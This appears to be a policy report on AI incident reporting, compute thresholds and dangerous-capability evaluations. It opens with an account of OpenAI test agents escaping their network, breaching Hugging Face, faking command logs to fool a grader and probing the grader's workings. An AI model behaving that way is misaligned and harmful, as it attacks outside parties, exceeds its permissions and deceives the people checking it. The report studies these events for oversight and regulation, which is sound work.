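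On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return their own secrets, and in the afternoon another agent ran commands on a server. Within 13 hours of that, agents had expanded from limited access on one machine to administrator access across several clusters. They ran code in 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

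The agents did this to pass a test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without attacking the program. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim of the attack was to find out how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had, but expecting a check was enough to change their behaviour.

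| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from first leak of Hugging Face's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get online through Artifactory; an OpenAI team sees related activity | 46 before |
| 27 June | Security alert; the test continues | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers the takeover of Artifactory | 6 before |
| 11 July | Hugging Face's servers leak secrets and run agents' commands | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 after |
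| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert about its own systems | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its part public | 10 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 46 after |

Some accounts date the attack from 9 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, which includes the agents' earlier moves through other organisations' systems.

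Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert about a separate intrusion, into OpenAI's research systems, eventually led the company to its own agents. Responders to that intrusion found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had lost.

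The breach had precursors. In May, as in July, agents that could not complete their tasks used a shared service to get online and ask one another for help. These signs were less clear at the time than they look now. OpenAI found some of the behaviour only after the breach, when it searched millions of old runs with better tools, and an alert about agents scanning a network may not look unusual during a hacking test. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

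The outside investigation also has limits. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded the events of May, and they could not run the research model themselves. Because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and caught it making errors. They warn that it may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably.

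### Did the law require a report?

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, although New York's law had not yet taken effect in July. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial harm was limited, so Arnold and Llerena conclude that only the deception category could apply. They wrote in July, before the two August reports, and the later evidence changes some of their answers.

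*Deception of the developer.* In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had simply used every available means to finish their tasks. Wijk and colleagues later found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made the record show one command while another ran. All were small trials of the technique. In their reasoning, the agents always aimed to fool the automated grader, and OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. A court might still treat fooling a developer's grader as deceiving the developer. One agent also wrote an innocent description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but this deceived Hugging Face, and the law concerns deception of the developer.

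The agents clearly got past OpenAI's network controls, but the law covers subverting controls or monitoring only when it is done through deception, and exploiting a software bug doesn't necessarily involve deception. Their use of forged administrator credentials on Artifactory comes closer to deception, because the credentials made the system treat an agent as someone with authority.

Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets the condition that the behaviour occur outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking against a set target, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.

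They consider *materially increased catastrophic risk* the hardest condition to meet, since a breach with no injuries is far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. They add that most improvements in AI models increase the possible consequences of a model's actions. In August, however, OpenAI called the breach the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation, and described the abilities involved as a critical shift in security. A regulator could cite those statements to argue that the condition was met.

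The argument for a mandatory report is therefore stronger than it looked in July, but OpenAI could still have reasonably concluded that it did not have to file one. The evidence of faked commands took five weeks to become public. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate an incident to find out whether it must report it, when the report is supposed to prompt the investigation. Even in a required report, the company would not have to state how hard the sandbox was to escape or whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

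Reporting deadlines don't help with failures nobody has discovered. In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access took place in June but wasn't discovered until August, and the government was notified in September. A deadline that runs from discovery, like California's 15-day limit, could have shortened the wait between August and September, but only better monitoring could have shortened the wait between June and August.

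### The dispute over near misses

Arnold and Llerena want the law to require incident reports even when no one has been harmed. At a minimum, these would cover model theft and loss of control. They would also base the duty to report on what can be learned from an event, so developers would report surprising behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think models used only inside a company need particular attention because they are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

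The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would have companies report most precursors voluntarily. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that broad reporting duties would make important reports harder to find among trivial ones, and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently. It also argues that companies would tell other developers less about problems if doing so could trigger a legal duty. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says this has already led to concrete safety improvements. Because its members would be subject to the new duties, there is reason to ask for evidence beyond their own account of the results.

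Experience elsewhere partly supports the Forum. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help people learn and hold companies responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages candid reports. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. Arnold and Llerena also accept that reporting has drawbacks. They would let companies send a brief notice first and the details later, cover less urgent events in periodic reports, and combine and anonymise some information.

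The Hugging Face breach offers some support for both voluntary sharing and a legal duty to report. Voluntary sharing worked for the software flaw. OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about it on 6 July, the day after discovering the takeover. But the leaders responsible for incident response could not have shared a warning about agents organising on a message board, because they did not know the board existed. A legal duty would not have given them that knowledge directly, though it might have pushed OpenAI to decide who should be told about such things.

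The Forum's worry about volume is also fair. The section of Artifactory that agents used for their main board held about 20 million files and folders, and no regulator could use a report on each suspicious one. But it is rare for a model under test to gain administrator control of its developer's systems, and such an event is easy to define. A law could require developers to report each case promptly and to report lesser attempts only as periodic counts.

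The reporting deadline would have to be short. If the takeover OpenAI discovered on 5 July had been reportable, a 15-day limit would have expired a week after the attack ended. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 8 July, three days before secrets leaked from Hugging Face's servers. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last. If that is right, requiring incident reports only after injuries would lose most of the warning they can give.

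### What no planned test would have found

ExploitGym was supposed to measure how well one agent could exploit one flaw. OpenAI believed it had isolated the 1,200 agents from one another, so it did not test what they would do if they made contact. Once they did, agents divided up the work, passed on their notes and pressed one another to take risks for the group. Some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. A score for a single agent would have understated that danger.

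The breach also revealed weaknesses in the test. Its designers had unintentionally included impossible tasks, which led agents to look for other ways to win. Agents reached the internet through the software store that OpenAI had provided so they could work offline. People can only write tests for possibilities they have thought of, and these surprises came from parts of the setup that nobody considered part of the test.

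Reports of real incidents can expose human failures at the company as well as failures of the model, provided investigators ask about both. No test of a model would have revealed that on-call staff would let the run continue after the June alert, or that eight days would pass between the first leak from Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Wijk and colleagues, however, had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

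Once an incident reveals a new kind of failure, developers can build a test for it. After the breach, OpenAI created one that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. In early experiments, that rate fell by more than 99 per cent when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its coding product.

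## Training compute as an early sign

OpenAI could have estimated how much computation it would use to train its agents before training began, but nobody could have reported the agents' message board until the agents existed. Large training runs occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them carefully. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the possibility of this early estimate as one reason for regulators to use training compute.

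### Counting operations in advance

The total depends mainly on two numbers that the developer chooses. One is *N*, the number of parameters, which are the learned numbers also known as weights. The other is *D*, the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the standard approximation for the training compute, *C*:

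*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The 6 is a count of operations for each parameter and each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. If a company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it will need about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ in California's law and the lapsed American executive order. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, *N* should include only the parameters used.

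A cloud provider can check whether a developer's compute total is plausible without seeing the model or its training data, because it knows how many chips it rented out and for how long. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, the run above would take about 16,000 of these chips 12 weeks, or longer in practice, because chips seldom reach their rated speed. The provider can't do this check if the developer owns its data centre, and the check is harder if the developer splits the work among several providers.

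### What scaling laws predict

Compute would be useless as a warning if it had no connection with what a model can do. The connection comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large the model became, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, at rates that depend on the constants. A developer can train a few small models, estimate the constants and forecast the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

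The forecast loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with breaking into hospital networks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Then, at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, the scores jumped well above chance. A regulator could not have predicted from the smooth decline in loss that arithmetic would emerge at that point.

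Some researchers think such jumps come from how performance is scored. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. If its chance of success on each step rises steadily from 60 to 90 per cent, its chance of completing the break-in rises from 0.6 to 35 per cent. Anyone tracking single steps would have seen gradual progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues in response that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that it is hard to choose the right gradual measure in advance. The dispute matters less for a compute report than it seems to, because an official has to test the model to see even smooth progress on single steps.

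Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations from compute to loss, from loss to capabilities, and from capabilities to risk, and acknowledge that none is perfect. If each correlation were 0.8, and compute and risk were related only through this chain, the correlation between them would be only about 0.5. The correlation between capabilities and risk is especially weak, because risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well hospitals, power companies and governments can cope.

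### How fast a threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes *C*₀ FLOP today will take *C*₀/*g*^*t* after *t* years. If *g* is 3, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. If *g* is 6, it will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is well under both the EU and American thresholds.

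Estimates of *g* vary widely. Ho and colleagues studied results from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the rate over the same period at about 2.1-fold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

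| Basis for the rate | Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years for an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| Round figure | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| Round figure | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
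| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $70 million. At the same prices, the run in the last row would cost about $20,000.

The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, while MIRI's figure includes later training. MIRI's figure is also based on a line through the most efficient models of each period. It may be too high, because developers may have tuned recent models to the benchmarks, and many recent models use more computation on each answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it was.

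How much progress seems to come from better methods also depends on the target researchers choose. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends in AI, explains this problem with an older study of image recognition. If the target is easy, early methods can reach it with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to add little. If it is hard, early methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute, so almost all the progress seems to come from better methods.

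Gundlach and colleagues found something similar when they compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of error, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower level. So the gain grows with the size of the run, and the measured rate of progress depends on which design is used as the baseline. They show that one series of modern models appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. They think better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain at very small scales over the whole period.

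If this is right, small developers benefit less from new methods than very large ones do, and compute thresholds become outdated more slowly than the usual figures suggest.

Their evidence is limited, though. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, less than 1/10,000 the size of the one in the example above, and the results for larger models are extrapolated. The erosion that matters for these laws, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, also happens among large models, where the gains should be greatest.

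Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known halving times: 8 months, estimated by Ho and colleagues; 6 months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and 7½ months, derived from the falling prices of open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale and gets estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed falls several-fold each year, possibly ten-fold or more, but adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If a regulator assumes a 3-fold yearly fall and the true rate is 6-fold,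 the threshold will be out of date in 15 months instead of 25.

### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier model in the series was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

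Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until recently, developers used about a hundred times as much computation on pre-training as on everything after it. From around September 2024, new techniques let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. This one change of method cuts the total about 9-fold, as much as two years of 3-fold annual efficiency gains would. A model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP could then need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

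These numbers are rough, because Epoch AI had to estimate both models' compute from outside and the tenfold saving varies with the benchmark. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because its experiments had grown. But the thresholds generally apply to the final run, and by that measure the more capable model looked like the smaller concern. GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs in the industry were growing fivefold a year.

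Epoch AI expected the trend to reverse and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders have little way to check, since public estimates of training compute are lacking for the closed frontier models of 2026.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and that developers would otherwise have to measure again after every small adjustment. The second reason was sound in 2024 but is weaker now. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent, it would match pre-training after eight months. For the same reason, Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much beyond a year. The EU's approach, which adds up the compute used for pre-training, later training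 and generating training data, now looks better. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists one that would go further by banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP in total and, separately, any post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

### Computation spent on the answer

A developer can also improve a trained model's results by letting it compute for longer. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem a thousand times and keep the best attempt. This is called inference scaling ("inference" means running a model after training).

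Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. If a model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and then given 10,000 times the usual inference, the exponent rises by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the model performs as though it had been trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP. A model below every threshold in force would then perform like one above them all. The research behind the rule gives a range of 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

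Ord says the main limit is that many techniques plateau, after which more computation brings no improvement, though developers were raising those plateaus quickly. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), extra inference helps most when a model is moderately good at a task, because a weaker model mostly repeats its failures and a stronger one has little left to gain. Ord adds that inference helps most on tasks where someone can check the solution objectively. Hacking is plausibly such a task, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

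The most serious problem with training compute as an early sign is that it excludes inference, the computation used to run a model, which can't be known when the developer files its report. A company can state how much computation it used to train a model, but not how much a customer, or a thief with a copy of the weights, will use for one attack next year. Ord doubts that adding inference to the threshold would work, because regulators would have to judge each use of a model rather than the model itself. He suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training equips them to benefit from heavy inference, though he admits this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

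If an ability at first requires so much inference that each task is very expensive, few people can afford to use it. Researchers may then have time to study it or demonstrate it to governments before it becomes cheap.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's good answers, which takes far less computation than training the larger model did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways to reach comparable capabilities while staying below a compute threshold.

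Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that can find flaws in hospital software, and a second company distils that model using 10²⁴ FLOP. Only the first company crosses a compute threshold. Epoch AI raises, but does not settle, the question of whether the second company should also count the computation used to train the first model. But a government that heard about the first model and tested it would already know about the ability the second model copies. That warning may come only shortly before the ability spreads. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

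Developers can also use distillation to make their best models more capable. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. The program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations before each move. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of that search, so that it could play nearly as well without searching, and repeated the process with the improved model. If the same method worked for general reasoning, a series of modest training runs could produce a large gain in ability, and a report on any single run would understate that gain.

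### A filter, or a mistake

Heim and Koessler know most of these weaknesses and still defend compute as a first filter. In their scheme, a company whose model crosses a compute threshold must notify the government and test the model, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which examines websites with at least 45 million monthly users more closely without assuming that every large website is harmful. Test scores measure danger more directly than compute does, but officials can't use them to decide which models to test because the scores don't exist until the testing is done.

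In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the filter itself is likely to fail. She points out that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number, and that small models were increasingly beating large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. She compares parameters rather than compute, and under the 6*ND* formula a small model can make up much of the difference in compute by training on more text. But GPT-5, which came out later, is a better example of her point than any she had in 2024.

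She proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. A moving threshold would keep the workload steady, which matters because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. But whether a model was covered would depend on how its compute compared with that of other models that year, not on how dangerous it was. If half of one year's models could disable a hospital, a rule covering the top 5 per cent would miss most of them.

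In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would go much further than a filter and use compute limits to stop large training runs. They prefer compute to dangerous-capability evaluations because evaluators cannot test for failures nobody has imagined. This is a good reason to want a signal that does not depend on a list of known dangers. They would also lower the limit whenever a new model matched the best earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. For example, if a model needed only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach scores that used to take 10²⁶, officials could divide the limit by five. This would handle efficiency gains reasonably well, but only after someone had trained and tested the more efficient model.

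The newest proposals are meant to cover inference directly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. They include having cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do, and keep records of use. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a preliminary screen. None of the 20 would be adequate against a technically skilled state that runs its own models. The review also covers large commercial providers rather than people who run models on their own machines. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording a training run does.

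These measures might make the signal more accurate, but they also delay it, because records of use begin only once a model is in use, when the first accident is already possible. Governments could instead find out who owns large numbers of chips, whatever the chips are for. *How to Catch a GPU* lists a proposal to license or monitor any computing cluster faster than 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly 3,200 A100s. Such a rule would cover both training and inference and give governments notice before either starts, but it would reveal even less about any particular model.

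### What a compute report is evidence of

A compute report is good evidence that a company is putting large resources into a model and will soon have something to test. An agency that hears of a run three months before it ends can find testers, ask about security and decide which abilities to examine first. The compute figure is most informative when it is far outside past experience. If a developer has never trained above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and announces a run of 5 × 10²⁶, the good behaviour of its earlier models is weaker evidence than usual that the new one will behave well.

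A notice that a model's total training compute has passed a threshold is poor evidence about any particular danger. It is no evidence about propensity, since two models with the same training compute can differ completely in what they tend to do. The absence of a notice is even weaker evidence, because it may mean that nobody is building a dangerous model or that somebody is building one by distillation, reinforcement learning or heavy inference on a small base model. A report would leave fewer of these gaps if it gave separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and generated training data, and named any larger model used as a teacher.

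Developers can understate training compute by leaving out part of the training or describing one large run as several small ones, but the chip owner's records and electricity bills will match the larger figure. A model that deliberately underperforms in a test can lower its score, but it cannot change the number of operations used to train it.

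## How dangerous-capability evaluations give warning

An official who has a compute report still needs a test to learn whether the model can break into a hospital's network. Testing takes far more work than counting operations, and the result depends on choices the testers make.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Testers start with a threat, such as criminals who steal one employee's password, enter a company's network and move from machine to machine until they control all of it. This normally takes skilled people many hours. If a model could do it unaided, people without those skills could attempt it too.

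Next, the testers need tasks that a computer can score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each task tests one skill in isolation, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network on which models can practise a whole attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

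The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, it explicitly told the model to attack and gave it network access. It allowed ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Models kept completing more steps as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit, so AISI expects that a higher token limit would have produced a higher score.

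The model took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. If AISI had counted only complete takeovers, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that could not complete the first step. Counting steps gives better early warning because it showed that Opus 4.6 could already complete half of them, although the later steps may be harder than the earlier ones.

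A score leads to action only if somebody has decided beforehand which score is too high. Companies set these limits in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that if a measure of risk reaches a set level, the company must bring its safeguards up to a matching level or pause. For example, a company might decide that once a model can finish the range, its weights must be secure against theft by most criminal groups.

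Few companies have written rules that clear. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But if a company hasn't written down what it will do in response to an evaluation result, an outsider who reads the result can't tell whether the company will act on it.

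### What a pass shows and what a failure leaves open

Mythos Preview's three successes show that it can take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside. The seven failures affect only the estimate of how often it succeeds, which matters less to an attacker who can try again. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test range had no defenders watching it and few of the security tools that a well-run company would have, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

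A failure is much weaker evidence than a success. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. But the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test gave little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model (a version saved later in its development) completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Anyone who had taken the first result as proof of safety would have been wrong, even though no new model had come out.

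Failures also show less when a test allows few attempts. Ten failed attempts can't rule out a success rate of a few per cent, and a criminal may be able to make hundreds more. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts in a joint British and American test, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, the same test would have recorded no successes about a third of the time. Moonshot later released the weights, so people can now run the model on their own machines and try as often as they can afford to.

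Testers can make failures more informative by choosing tasks that the dangerous ability depends on. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are less capable than the leading ones, calls for tasks where failure makes it very likely that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and where the model still fails after a serious effort to make it succeed. That effort should match what someone who stole the model's weights might try, such as further training on harmful tasks, better tools or several copies of the model working together. For example, a model that still can't get from one machine to a second probably can't take over a network of fifty.

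The argument is sound as long as the task really is a prerequisite. A model might find a way to do harm without doing the task, much as OpenAI's agents got online through Artifactory. The score can also be wrong because the model has seen the answers or is underperforming on purpose.

### Time horizons

A cyber range shows whether a model can carry out one particular attack, but it shows little about how quickly models are improving, which someone planning ahead needs to know. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon to measure this. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is how long a human expert takes.

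METR, which devised the measure, hires professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *b* is 1 and *h* is four hours, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person one hour, so its 80 per cent horizon is one hour.

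A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people four hours. The four hours are a person's working time, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The success rate is also an average, so the model's odds can be much better or worse on a particular four-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous task could easily be among those a model always completes, even if it would take a person much longer than the model's horizon.

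METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions, require no knowledge of a particular workplace, and can be scored by a program. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the tasks so unrealistic, and that the sample of people who did them was so small and biased, that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about AI's effect on jobs or its larger risks. METR itself found that models do worse on messier tasks and when a person judges the whole result. The tidiness of the tasks is a serious objection to using the horizon to forecast office work. It matters less for hacking, where the attacker can also clearly tell whether the attack worked.

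To measure a model's time horizon, testers need tasks that the model fails, and they have been running out of them. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November it added much longer tasks and more tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

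AISI calculates a similar horizon for hacking, at 80 per cent success. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget it uses on its ranges, because without the limit recent models solve nearly every task and it can no longer calculate a horizon. The limit keeps scores comparable from year to year but makes every score too low. The AISI horizon is therefore useful for tracking how fast hacking ability is growing, but it is poor evidence of how much a model can do for a well-funded attacker.

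If a horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. AISI estimates from METR's data that the 80 per cent horizon for software has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. The calculations below round this to four months.

### How long a danger can go unnoticed

A model can exceed a dangerous level of capability without any test detecting it. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) worked out how likely this is and how long it lasts. They place all dangers on one scale, from mild to severe, and rank the tests along it. A test for a danger more severe than the model is capable of always comes back negative. The testers' estimate is the most severe danger that any test has found, so it is a lower bound on the model's true level.

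How good the estimate is depends on test sensitivity, *k*, which is roughly the number of effective tests for each unit of the scale. Suppose a model is *x* units past the dangerous level. Divide that stretch into *n* small slices, each with a chance of *kx*/*n* of containing a test that catches the model. The chance that every slice misses is (1 − *kx*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*kx*) as the slices get smaller. So the chance of detecting that the model has crossed the line is

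1 − exp(−*kx*)

Let one unit be one doubling of ability, with a doubling every four months.

| | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection one doubling past the line | 39% | 86% |
| Chance of detection two doublings past the line | 63% | 98% |
| Distance at which detection reaches 90% | 4.6 doublings | 1.15 doublings |
| Time to cover that distance | 18 months | 5 months |
| Growth in ability over that time | 24-fold | 2.2-fold |

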